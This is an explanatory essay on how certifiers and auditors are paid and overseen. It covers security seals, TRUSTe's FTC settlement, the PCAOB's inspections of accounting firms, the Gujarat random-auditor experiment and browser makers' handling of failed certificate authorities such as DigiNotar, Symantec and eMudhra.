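The site owner paid between $84 and $2,388 a year. The provider's scanner tried a list of automated attacks on the site, usually every day or every week, and reported any weaknesses to the owner. Most providers gave the owner a few days to fix a problem. If the owner did not, the seal usually stopped appearing, so visitors could not tell a site that had failed from one that had never bought a seal. Shoppers had no reason to notice a missing seal, unlike the city inspectors who had looked for UL's label.

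Three of the ten providers left the seal up after a failure. One of them was Norton, whose seal was the most common in the study.

Van Goethem and colleagues found 8,302 sites with one of these seals, about a third of them shops. They matched 2,238 of the sites with others of the same type and similar popularity that had no seal, and checked for nine signs of good or bad security practice. Only three differed between the groups by more than chance would explain. Sites with seals more often protected their cookies from theft by malicious scripts (42% against 30%), while sites without seals more often protected against forged form submissions (12% against 6%) and against other pages embedding their content (5% against 4%). These signs reflect careful maintenance and do not measure break-ins, but they give no reason to think that the sites with seals were safer.

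The researchers then asked 1,000 certified sites for permission to test them by hand, and nine agreed. With eight hours for each site, they found severe weaknesses in seven. Four of the nine were shops, and at three of these they could order goods at prices they chose. Nine volunteers out of 1,000 are a poor sample, so the true failure rate could be quite different. But the scanners had missed easily found weaknesses in six of the nine.

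For the third test, the researchers built an online shop with twelve known flaws and bought seals or free trials from eight providers. The best provider found five of the eleven flaws that its service covered, and two providers found none. Those two used tools that list a server's open connections and look for certain files, which cannot find most faults in a shop's own pages. Three ordinary vulnerability scanners, which anyone could buy without a seal, each found five or six of eleven. Automatic scanning was evidently limited, but most of the seal companies did worse than the standard tools.

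Van Goethem and colleagues suggest a reason for this. A security tester can ignore a scanner's false alarm, but if a false alarm makes a seal disappear, the paying client will be angry. The provider therefore has a reason to make its scanner less sensitive, even if it then misses more vulnerabilities. The insurers behind UL had the opposite incentive, because missed hazards cost them money.

The researchers also found that security seals could, in some circumstances, help attackers.

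### Why a seal can sell without informing

Site owners kept buying seals because they expected to sell more. Providers' advertisements quoted clients who reported sales increases of 5% to 20%, and contained much less about weaknesses found. Early academic studies had conflicting results. Van Goethem and colleagues cite one study in which seals had no effect on shoppers' trust, and a survey of 106 students in which a seal was associated with a better opinion of the product.

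Stronger evidence came from experiments on real shoppers. *The value of third-party assurance seals in online retailing* (Özpolat, Gao and colleagues, 2013) covered 9,098 shopping sessions at one retailer, where visitors were randomly shown the site with or without a seal. Those who saw the seal were more likely to buy. *Getting the Most out of Third Party Trust Seals* (Özpolat and Jank, 2015) extended this to more than a quarter of a million transactions at 493 retailers. Seals worked better for small retailers and for new shoppers, but displaying more than two could reduce sales. A large seal provider ran the experiments and supplied the data for both papers. It had an interest in a favourable result, although random assignment makes such a result unlikely to arise by accident.

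These results are compatible with Edelman's and with *Clubbing Seals*. Random assignment makes the experiments convincing, but it also prevents them from measuring what the seal indicates about a shop. Both groups of visitors saw the same shop with the same security, so the extra purchases came entirely from what shoppers believed about the seal, and a seal that indicated nothing could have produced the same increase.

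Shoppers also had little chance to correct their beliefs. Someone who gets a lot of junk mail, or whose card number is stolen, has usually given the same details to dozens of sites and cannot tell which one was at fault. Shop owners can measure how a seal affects sales, so they will choose the one that increases sales the most. A provider that tests more strictly will lose clients without gaining any trust from shoppers, who cannot see the difference.

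The seals were most profitable for small shops with new customers. These customers most needed a trustworthy seal because they did not know the shop, but a fake seal would also have been very useful to the shop.

The scans had some value for a small shop with no security staff, which got a partial list of its weaknesses for a few hundred dollars a year. But an ordinary scanner could have provided that list, and the shop didn't need to display the result to customers, who would take it to mean much more.

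### The FTC's case against TRUSTe

In November 2014 the FTC charged TRUSTe with deceiving consumers. TRUSTe had told the public that it re-examined every certified company each year to catch changes such as new uses of personal data. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc.*, TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and January 2013.

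The second charge was that, after becoming a for-profit company in July 2008, TRUSTe kept recertifying sites whose privacy policies still called it an independent non-profit. It had required members to include that description before the change. It told members about the change and issued a press release, but recertified some sites with the old wording until the autumn of 2013. The description mattered because a certifier with no shareholders seems to have less reason to approve a bad customer.

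TRUSTe settled with the FTC. TRUSTe (2014) said it had missed fewer than 10% of the reviews due, all for clients on multi-year contracts. *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC* (Privacy Laws & Business, 2014) reports its chief executive, Chris Babel, as saying that more than 90% of those clients had two-year contracts, so TRUSTe had reviewed most of them every other year. If so, the lapse in surveillance was modest, but some clients still kept the seal for a whole year without the review it depended on.

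The FTC charged TRUSTe with misdescribing its own procedures and status, not with certifying bad sites. Misdescription is much easier to prove than a poor standard. A certifier that promised very little and kept its promise would not have faced these charges. Edelman's findings, which had been available to the FTC since 2006, raised a more basic problem than missed paperwork.

The FTC's order against TRUSTe became final in March 2015 (FTC, 2015). It barred TRUSTe from misrepresenting its process or status and required it to pay $200,000, which works out to at most $200 for each missed review. A single client could pay TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year. Each violation of the order could bring a penalty of up to $16,000. FTC chair Edith Ramirez still said that self-regulation had an important role in protecting consumers.

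The order also increased TRUSTe's reporting duties as a certifier under the children's privacy law of 1998. Under that law, an FTC-approved programme could discipline a member site itself instead of the FTC investigating, so a lax check could protect a site from the regulator as well as reassure its visitors. In 2017 New York's attorney general alleged that TRUSTe had failed to check properly whether children's sites were running other companies' tracking software, according to Hunton Privacy Blog's *Privacy Compliance Company Agrees to a Settlement* (2017). TRUSTe paid $100,000 to settle and said the problem predated the FTC's order.

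## Accounting audits after the dot-com crash: who inspects and who pays

TRUSTe could skip its annual reviews for years because no outside body regularly checked its work. Until 2002 the accounting firms that audit American public companies were in a similar position, although far more money depended on them. The law requires a public company to hire an outside auditor to give an opinion on whether its yearly accounts are fair. The company chooses and pays the auditor, and an investor who doubts the opinion has no practical way to repeat the audit.

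### Enron, WorldCom and the end of Arthur Andersen

Share prices fell long before the accounting scandals. The Nasdaq index, which includes many technology companies, peaked in March 2000 and had lost about 60% of its value by the time the energy trader Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. PCAOB's *Furthering Our Special Relationship*, a speech from the board that now oversees auditors, attributes both the loss of confidence in company accounts and the fall in the markets to failed audits. The timing fits the loss of confidence much better than the fall in prices, because trust in audited accounts collapsed mostly between late 2001 and the summer of 2002.

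Enron had kept debts and losses out of its accounts by placing them in partnerships, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, began to investigate, Andersen's staff shredded documents. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. That month WorldCom, a telecoms company that Andersen also audited, admitted that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary expenses as investments, which made it look profitable. Andersen stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but by then little of the firm remained.

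Andersen's fall is hard to reconcile with the theory that the prospect of future business keeps a certifier honest. Enron provided less than 1% of the firm's annual revenue of more than $9 billion, so approving bad accounts to keep one client made no sense for the firm as a whole. But the partners who ran the audit depended on Enron much more than the firm did. They stood to gain by keeping Enron's business, while thousands of colleagues shared the risk.

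The scandals also discredited peer review, the system in which accounting firms checked one another's work. The profession paid for the reviews, and even a large firm had one only every three years. In January 2002, weeks after Enron's bankruptcy, Deloitte gave Andersen a clean review. A large firm had little reason to be harsh on a rival when another rival would soon be reviewing it. According to *Keynote Address*, another speech from the oversight board, people also asked whether auditors could be independent while the managers they examined hired and paid them. Congress acted on the problems with peer review but only partly on auditors' dependence on managers.

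### How the oversight board works

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in July 2002, created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that inspects the accounting firms that audit public companies. The SEC appoints its five members, approves its budget and standards, and hears appeals against its penalties. Most of the board's money comes from a compulsory fee on public companies rather than from the firms it inspects.

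A firm must register with the board before it can audit an American public company. This is a form of accreditation, and the board can revoke it. The board can also fine firms and ban individual accountants. It writes the auditing standards, which the profession used to write for itself.

The board inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and the rest at least once every three years. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2019) describes the procedure. Inspectors choose some of the firm's audits, read the files and question the staff. If they think an audit lacked enough evidence, the firm can respond. If the response does not satisfy them, the board includes the finding in a public report, and the firm must do the missing work and change how it handles later audits. Inspectors also examine the firm's quality controls. The board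 keeps its criticisms of those controls secret for 12 months, then publishes them only if the firm has not fixed the problem.

The Act also limited the other services an auditor could sell to an audit client. A firm can no longer keep a client's books, design its financial computer systems or run its internal audit. It can still give tax advice if the client's audit committee, a group of independent directors, approves beforehand. The lead partner on an audit must change every five years, but the firm can stay indefinitely. Three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of making companies change audit firms, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

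Companies still choose and pay their auditors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act moved the decision from managers to the audit committee, but managers seem to have kept much of their influence in practice. The American Accounting Association summarises interviews with 21 partners at the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers). The partners thought that audit committees had become more diligent, but that managers often still had the most influence over hiring and firing the auditor. Auditors usually settled difficult accounting questions with managers before the committee heard about them.

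### Did inspection improve audits?

The best evidence is about whether investors trusted company accounts. Gipper and colleagues measured how strongly share prices reacted when a company's profits differed from analysts' forecasts. Investors should react more to such news if they trust the accounts than if they suspect the figures are wrong.

The study compared 4,289 companies whose American auditors came under the new system with 579 foreign companies listed on American exchanges, whose auditors abroad the board did not yet inspect. Share prices in the first group reacted almost 20% more strongly to earnings news than before, relative to the foreign companies. A surprise that would once have moved a share price by 5% would now move it by about 6%. The effect was weak after the board's limited inspections in 2003 and clearer after its first full inspections in 2004.

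A lot else changed after Enron, so investors might have regained trust anyway or responded to other parts of the Act. But the effect was not concentrated among Andersen's former clients, and it was even stronger among companies exempt from the Act's rule on auditing internal controls. The study also covered small accounting firms, which the board inspected in turn over three years, so clients of firms still waiting could serve as the comparison. The result was similar, though that sample was much smaller.

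Like the experiments with website seals, this study measured trust, not whether it was justified. Investors were better placed than online shoppers to judge this, because they could use published inspection reports and the work of professional analysts. The study could not separate the effect of inspections from that of new standards or penalties, and it did not weigh the benefits against the costs. Two of its three authors had worked with the board as a research fellow and an adviser, though the board did not fund the study.

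Evidence on the audits themselves points the same way but is less direct. Gipper and colleagues cite DeFond and Lennox, who found that inspections improved audits of companies' internal controls. Hanlon and Shroff (2022) surveyed 170 inspectors in 20 countries for *Insights into auditor public oversight boards*. Most thought auditors often changed their procedures after an inspection, mainly to avoid public criticism and penalties. Inspectors have a reason to believe their work matters, but some also said that auditors cared more about keeping fees low than about quality.

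Carson, Lamoreaux and colleagues (2025) studied similar boards around the world in *Establishment of National Public Audit Oversight Boards*. According to Amsterdam Business School's *Auditing the auditors*, audit quality improved in countries that set up these boards, with some evidence that publishing the findings and enforcing the rules helped.

### Complaints about cost, secrecy and results

Critics say that inspectors reward paperwork. An auditor who expects an inspection may spend extra hours documenting work without doing it any better, and the client pays for those hours. Gipper and colleagues quote three accounting scholars who called the inspection model "inefficient and dysfunctional". The market study addresses part of this complaint by showing that investors did respond, but it does not show whether the response was worth the money.

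Inspection reports do not name the companies whose audits were deficient. Investors can learn that 13% of the KPMG audits that inspectors chose were deficient, but not whether one of them was the audit of a company they own shares in. A deficient audit is one with too little evidence, so the accounts may still be correct. Withholding the names protects such companies, but it also makes the reports more useful for comparing accounting firms than for choosing shares.

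The secrecy also made inside information valuable. KPMG hired people from the board who obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and its staff used the lists to improve the files in advance. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating on training exams. When a firm can prepare for an inspection, the results provide little evidence about the quality of its other audits.

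Twenty years after the first inspections, inspectors still found deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits they reviewed. This rate cannot be applied to all the firms' audits, because the board mostly inspects those it considers risky. It also does not show whether auditors improved, since inspectors may have become stricter. But 26% is high for the kind of failing Sarbanes-Oxley was meant to fix.

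| Year of inspection | Share of inspected Big Four audits with serious deficiencies |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the board for 12 years, doubts the latest figure. Ernst & Young's deficiency rate fell from 37% in 2023 to 28% in 2024 and 5% in 2025. With 64 inspected audits at each firm, Kramer puts the odds of the last year's drop happening by chance at 1 in 6,000. That makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the inspectors may have changed which audits they chose.

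Kramer suspects that the firms persuaded the board to drop findings. The law lets a firm challenge a draft report before publication. The 2026 reports were dated from 21 May to 22 July, with Ernst & Young's last, whereas all four of the previous year's reports had the same date. The board's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, and his chief of staff both used to work at Ernst & Young, as did the SEC's chief accountant. The board published no study explaining the improvement, although it had published one for a smaller improvement the year before. Kramer admits to speculating about a process the law keeps secret. The firms may really have improved, since their results were already getting better, but the published evidence is not enough to tell.

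### The board in 2026

The board was weaker in 2026 than two years earlier. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2025 that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and made it reduce its staff. A large law firm told clients there had "never been a better time" to challenge inspection findings.

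Logothetis planned to revamp the inspection programme and the board's new quality-control standard (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). In August the board was preparing to close the office that represented investors (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It is still pursuing enforcement, and in November it set up five specialist units to investigate misconduct (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*).

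Andersen's collapse also made it harder for the board to use its strongest penalty, revoking a firm's registration. Only four firms are large enough to audit most of the biggest companies, and they audit about 80% of the American stock market by value. If one of them lost its registration, hundreds of companies would have to find a new auditor, and the largest would have only the other three to choose from. The threat is not very believable because carrying it out would do so much damage to everyone else.

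### The Gujarat experiment

Sarbanes-Oxley added an inspector but left companies paying their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that went further by changing who chose and paid the auditor.

Since 1996, a court order had required highly polluting factories in Gujarat to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the state regulator. The rules barred audit firms from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row and allowed the regulator to disqualify firms that filed false reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently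 not taking all the measurements.

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, and randomly put about half of them into a new system for 2009 and 2010. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for a full audit and a modest profit.
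- Engineers from independent colleges re-measured a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also re-measured pollution at some of the factories that still chose and paid their own auditors, so the researchers could compare reported and actual pollution under both systems.

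| Share of readings | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the legal limit, according to re-measurement | 56% | 62% |
| Airborne particles just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles just under the limit, according to re-measurement | 19% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors overstated compliance by 29 percentage points. The new system cut this to about 5 points. Under the usual system, auditors reported particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit for most factories, which suggests they cheated by choosing numbers low enough to look legal but not so low as to look suspicious. The new system reduced this clustering but did not end it.

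About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at the others. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research network that ran the study, reports a 28% reduction. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the estimated difference. Capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, although the researchers give good reasons to think that those readings were genuine.

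The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. This is because accurate audits reduced pollution only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory exceeded it by less than 50%.

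### Which part of the package worked

The experiment randomly assigned factories to the whole package, so it is strong evidence that the package worked. It had too few factories to test each part separately, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from the random assignment of auditors, central payment, the higher fee, re-measurement or the bonus.

Several audit firms worked in both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at factories in the new one. The improvement therefore did not come from honest firms choosing to join, or from extra income making auditors more scrupulous in general. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this evidence is weaker because something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump.

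Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If auditors were paid more but not checked, they could keep the extra money or pass it back to the factory. If they were checked but not randomly assigned, lenient auditors would still attract more customers. If they were randomly assigned at the old price, the fee would not cover the cost of the measurements. The argument is persuasive, but it comes from economic reasoning rather than the experiment.

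Italy provides better evidence on the effect of assignment alone. Mayors used to choose the auditors of their towns' budgets, until a 2011 reform replaced this with a random draw. According to Accounting Today's *Study finds selecting auditors randomly leads to financial improvement*, the draw began in each town when the current auditor's term expired, while the other parts of the reform applied at once, so towns that had switched could be compared with those that had not. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, found that towns with randomly assigned auditors ran better surpluses and repaid more debt, especially where auditors had been at the greatest risk of capture. The gains were also larger with more expert auditors, so a random draw may bring smaller gains if it picks less expert ones. Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, not the accuracy of their audits.

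Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, and neither the factory nor the regulator can influence the choice. But factories still pay for their audits, at a fixed price, according to J-PAL. If the scheme works as well as the experiment did, the important change was probably that factories could no longer choose their auditor or bargain over the fee. J-PAL gives no figures on how accurate audits have been since 2015.

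### Inspecting auditors or changing who hires them

The PCAOB makes a bad audit riskier for an accounting firm, but the firm can still lose a client by being strict. In the Gujarat experiment, random assignment and guaranteed fees removed that fear, and auditors' work was also inspected. Inspection alone has to be frequent and severe enough to outweigh the wish to keep a client, so it is more exposed to budget cuts. Random assignment still requires inspectors, because an auditor with a guaranteed fee might do no work. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who repeated the measurements could also start colluding with auditors over a longer period.

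Gujarat's method is hard to copy in accounting. An engineer can take a second sample from the same pipe ten days later and compare the two readings. An accounting inspector has to judge whether the auditor gathered enough evidence, for example about the value of a bank's loans, and experts can reasonably disagree. A new auditor also needs time to learn a large company's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than a year.

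Another obstacle is the small number of firms. A random draw for a large bank's audit would have four realistic candidates, and the independence rules would exclude any that had recently done prohibited work for the bank. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar oversight board for AI auditors and calls for urgent work on other ways to pay them.

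## Web certificate authorities after the DigiNotar breach, 2011–2026

Browser makers, like the American accounting board, oversee firms that many others depend on. They decide which certificate authorities (the companies that issue certificates to websites) their browsers will trust, and they have found ways to shut out even large ones. In an early case, in 2011, they shut out DigiNotar, a small Dutch authority.

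### What a certificate proves

A website certificate ties a domain name, such as example.com, to a public key, a long number that a visitor's browser uses to set up an encrypted connection. The site keeps the matching private key secret. Without a certificate, somebody who controlled the visitor's network could substitute their own key, pose as the visitor's bank and read everything the visitor typed there.

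Before issuing a certificate, the authority checks that the applicant controls the domain, usually by asking the applicant to publish a code there. An ordinary certificate shows only that visitors have reached the site named in the address bar, so a fraudster can register a domain and get a valid certificate for it. Many people took the browser's padlock icon for a general sign of safety, and Google replaced it in Chrome with a neutral icon in 2023.

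*OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026) explains that users can hardly know which certificate authorities to trust, so browser makers keep a list for them. An authority on the list uses its root key to sign intermediate certificates, and the intermediates' keys sign the certificates of websites. According to *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026), the browser automatically checks each signature against the signer's key and whether the website's certificate is still valid. If a check fails, the visitor gets a full-page warning. Few sites could do business if visitors saw that warning, so browser makers control access to the web's visitors much as Nintendo controlled access to its console.

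Any authority that browsers trust can issue a certificate for any domain, so, as *Do CAA, CT, and DANE Interlink in Certificate Deployments?* (2024) points out, a compromised one is a risk to everybody who relies on the system. A bank may buy from a careful authority, but a forged certificate from a careless one will fool its customers just as well. Site owners get no extra protection from a stricter authority, and visitors do not choose the authority, so the usual reward for quality is missing. Domain owners can publish a list of the authorities allowed to issue for them, and authorities have had to obey it since 2017, but a hacker who has taken over an authority's computers can ignore it.

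### The DigiNotar break-in

DigiNotar had about 50 employees and issued certificates for the Dutch government's online services and for ordinary websites. An intruder was in its network by 17 June 2011. The first known fraudulent certificate dates from 10 July, according to Dark Reading's *Stolen Digital Certificates Compromised CIA, MI6, Tor*. Investigators eventually listed 531 fraudulent certificates for 344 domain names, as IEEE Spectrum's *DigiNotar Certificate Authority Breach Crashes e-Government in the Netherlands* reports. Some were for Google, Facebook, Skype and Microsoft.

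Somebody used the Google certificate to intercept Gmail traffic in Iran. IEEE Spectrum reports about 300,000 compromised accounts. That number appears to be a count of internet addresses that sent requests to DigiNotar's server to check whether the Google certificate was valid, so the number of people affected is uncertain.

DigiNotar discovered fraudulent certificates in July and revoked those it knew about, but did not publicly admit the breach until after the attacks on Google's users came to light in late August. An Iranian user had noticed a warning in Chrome, which contained a short list of the authorities allowed to issue certificates for Google's sites. Most other sites had no such protection, so the fraud might have gone on much longer if the attacker had avoided Google.

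DigiNotar had passed its audits, and PricewaterhouseCoopers had certified that it met a European standard for certificate authorities. But the security firm Fox-IT examined DigiNotar's network and found weak passwords, no antivirus software on some servers, and critical servers that anyone on the local network could reach, according to SC Media's *DigiNotar breach fallout widens as more details emerge*. Either the auditors did not look for such basic faults or they did not think them serious enough to fail the company.

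The intruder had also deleted log files, so nobody could establish how many fraudulent certificates existed (CCDCOE's *DigiNotar (2011)*). Browser makers therefore had to reject all of DigiNotar's certificates, including the genuine ones. The Dutch government took over DigiNotar's systems on 3 September and warned residents that they could no longer trust the country's digital ID system. DigiNotar went bankrupt on 20 September, about three weeks after the breach became public.

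Another case, from March 2011, shows how much the missing records mattered. An attacker used a partner of Comodo, a much larger authority, to obtain nine fraudulent certificates. Comodo quickly identified the nine to the browser makers, so they blocked only those certificates, and Comodo stayed in business.

DigiNotar's fall damaged confidence in other certificate authorities. GlobalSign, one of the larger ones, stopped issuing certificates for several days in September 2011 because an anonymous hacker claimed to have broken into it too. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, subtitled its *Analysis of 'Operation Black Tulip'* "Certificate authorities lose authority". The fall did not damage web commerce, and American online retail sales grew by about 16% that year.

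### Common rules and yearly audits

The CA/Browser Forum, an industry body of authorities and browser makers, had been drafting common rules before DigiNotar's breach. It adopted them in late 2011, and they took effect in July 2012. These Baseline Requirements specify how an authority must check that an applicant controls a domain, what kinds of key it may use and how it must protect them. They also set deadlines for revoking faulty certificates, now 24 hours for the most serious faults and five days for others. The forum cannot punish anyone, so the rules have force only because browser makers require authorities to follow them.

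Browser makers also require an outside audit every year. The authority chooses and pays the auditor, as a public company does, but browser makers read the reports, can refuse an auditor and have little to gain from a lenient one. In 2016 Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, found that the Chinese authority WoSign had backdated certificates to get round a ban on an outdated type of signature, and had concealed its purchase of another authority, StartCom. Mozilla stopped trusting new certificates from both companies and stopped accepting audits by Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign.

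Even an honest auditor can easily miss a few bad certificates. Under the Baseline Requirements, authorities must review a random sample of at least 3% of their own certificates every quarter. If 10 of 100,000 certificates are fraudulent, the chance that a 3% sample contains none of them is about 0.97¹⁰, or 74%. A reviewer who does pick one may still see nothing wrong with it, because only the domain's owner knows for certain whether they requested it.

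### Certificate Transparency

Two Google engineers proposed a different kind of check in November 2011. Their system, Certificate Transparency, puts certificates in public logs, where anybody can look for mistakes. It works in four steps:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends its contents to several independent logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry, normally within 24 hours.
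3. The authority puts the timestamps in the certificate, and browsers reject certificates that do not have enough of them.
4. Outside monitors download the logs and alert domain owners to new certificates in their names.

A log can add entries but cannot secretly change or delete them. Its software turns each entry into a short fingerprint, then combines the fingerprints in pairs, repeating until one remains. Changing any entry would change that final fingerprint, so outsiders can detect tampering by comparing it with an earlier one. Checking that a certificate is in a log of a billion takes only about 30 fingerprints, because doubling the size of the log adds one more.

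A browser normally checks only that the timestamps are genuine, not that the logs have published the certificate, so a dishonest log operator could sign a timestamp and leave the certificate out. Chrome therefore requires timestamps from logs run by at least two operators, so hiding a certificate this way would take at least two dishonest operators.

Chrome required timestamps from the logs for the most expensive type of certificate from 2015 and for all new certificates from 30 April 2018. Apple followed later in 2018 and Firefox in 2025. The logs would not have kept the intruder out of DigiNotar, but an attacker who wants a forged certificate to work in these browsers now has to publish it, and the domain's real owner can find it within about a day.

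### Symantec and the use of cut-off dates

The first big test of the logs came in September 2015, when Google found a certificate for google.com in them that it had never requested. Symantec's staff had issued it for testing. Symantec examined its own records and reported 23 test certificates, but outsiders soon found more in the logs. Its next count was 164 for domains belonging to others and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered, which meant its first review had missed most of them.

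In January 2017 an outside researcher found another batch of improperly issued Symantec certificates. Symantec had let partner companies approve certificates with too little supervision. Google estimated that at least 30,000 certificates rested on checks it could no longer trust, while Symantec counted only the 127 it knew to be faulty. Google's count was more useful for deciding whether to trust Symantec, though it does not mean that 30,000 certificates went to the wrong people.

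Symantec's brands had about 17% of the market, so removing them overnight would have broken a large number of websites. Chrome instead rejected Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October 2018, more than a year after Google announced its plan. Symantec had sold the business in 2017 to a rival, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake of about 30% in DigiCert. The long transition made the threat of removal believable, but users had to keep relying on Symantec's certificates in the meantime.

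Browser makers have since found a gentler way to stop trusting an authority. They refuse any of its certificates whose first log timestamp is after a set date, while older ones work until they expire. The authority could not evade this by backdating certificates, as WoSign did, because the date comes from the logs.

| Authority | Year of action | Main reason | What happened to the business |
|---|---|---|---|
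| DigiNotar | 2011 | Fraudulent certificates after a concealed break-in | Bankrupt |
| WoSign and StartCom | 2016 | Backdating and a concealed takeover | StartCom closed in 2018 |
| Symantec | 2017–18 | Poor checks and badly supervised partners | Sold to DigiCert |
| Entrust | 2024 | Repeated rule-breaking and late revocations | Sold to Sectigo |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | 2025 | Repeated rule-breaking and unkept promises | Chrome refused new certificates after 31 July |
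| eMudhra | 2026 | Guessable keys and unconvincing answers | Left the website certificate business |

In 2024, Entrust, a well-known American company, was slow to revoke more than 26,000 certificates with a technical omission, missing the deadline set by the rules. Google said in June that Entrust had repeatedly failed to keep its promises to improve. Chrome refused its new certificates from that November, although Entrust had not suffered a break-in. The omission put hardly anybody at risk, but Google was concerned that a company that ignored a deadline over something harmless might also ignore one in an emergency.

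### eMudhra's guessable keys

In October 2026, it became public that eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority, had eight intermediate certificates with private keys that anyone could work out. This was the most serious failure since DigiNotar. Each key should have been a random 384-bit number, which has more than 100 digits, but all eight were whole numbers below 256. Helme (2026) reported in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* that one was 4, another 56 and another 115.

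In this type of cryptography, software calculates the public key by multiplying a fixed point on a curve by the private number. Nobody knows a practical way to reverse the calculation when the number is huge, but here there were only 255 possibilities, so anyone could try them all and see which one produced the public key in the certificate. Helme recovered all eight keys on a laptop in under a second, according to *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys* (Otto, 2026). An attacker with any of the keys for website certificates could have forged a certificate for any site.

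The mistake happened on 30 April 2025. eMudhra created sound keys in secure hardware, then rehearsed exporting them because some customers wanted the keys kept in American or European data centres. A flaw in the script produced a second, weak set of keys with the same labels, and staff used that set for the certificates. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, points out that both the export requirement and the rehearsal were meant to improve security.

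eMudhra said the flaw went undetected for 18 months, including by two independent audits (Greig, 2026, *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*). In 2018, during eMudhra's application to join Firefox's list of trusted certificate authorities, Mozilla had marked the company's auditor and three audit reports as verified.

Public scrutiny was also slow to find the fault. The certificates were open to inspection for about 18 months, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*, and one test of each key would have exposed it. In June 2025 Mozilla's monitoring service found that eMudhra had signed six lists of revoked certificates with the wrong private key, according to Mozilla Bugzilla (2025), the organisation's public case tracker. Two keys with the same label would produce exactly this error, so it was probably an early sign of the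 same mistake. Mozilla closed that case within about two months. Publication gave outsiders the chance to find a fault that the audits had missed, but somebody still had to think of looking for it.

Mozilla received a researcher's report of the keys at 20:06 UTC on Saturday 17 October and had blocked the certificates by 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Chrome also blocked them within hours, Apple on Monday and Microsoft on Tuesday. Chrome and Firefox users did not have to update or restart their browsers.

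Other software was harder to fix, because many products contain their own copies of the list of trusted authorities. Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026) said part of the internet was still exposed on 30 October. India's computer emergency team had seen no malicious use of the keys by 21 October, but it is not known whether anyone misused them.

Browser makers then asked how eMudhra had handled its other keys. Eight more intermediates had strong keys but came from the same session, and their private keys had passed through the memory of an ordinary computer outside the secure hardware. eMudhra revoked those too, according to *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026). No public log could have revealed this fault, because the certificates looked normal. It came to light only because browser makers could remove an authority from the list if it didn't answer their questions.

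The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* explains that eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the risk was limited to the weak keys. Chrome refused any new certificate under eMudhra's remaining root after 16 November. Strausz's model relies on the threat of lost future business. That threat was weak in certificates alone, because they brought in about 1% of eMudhra's revenue and the company had already decided to stop selling them. But its shares fell 40% in two days, so investors thought the failure would hurt the rest of the company.

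### Extended validation and the green company name

From 2007, authorities also sold extended-validation certificates, which cost more because the authority checked that a legally registered company was behind the site. Browsers displayed the company's name in green beside the address. In theory, this gave shoppers some evidence of who they were dealing with, which ordinary certificates did not provide.

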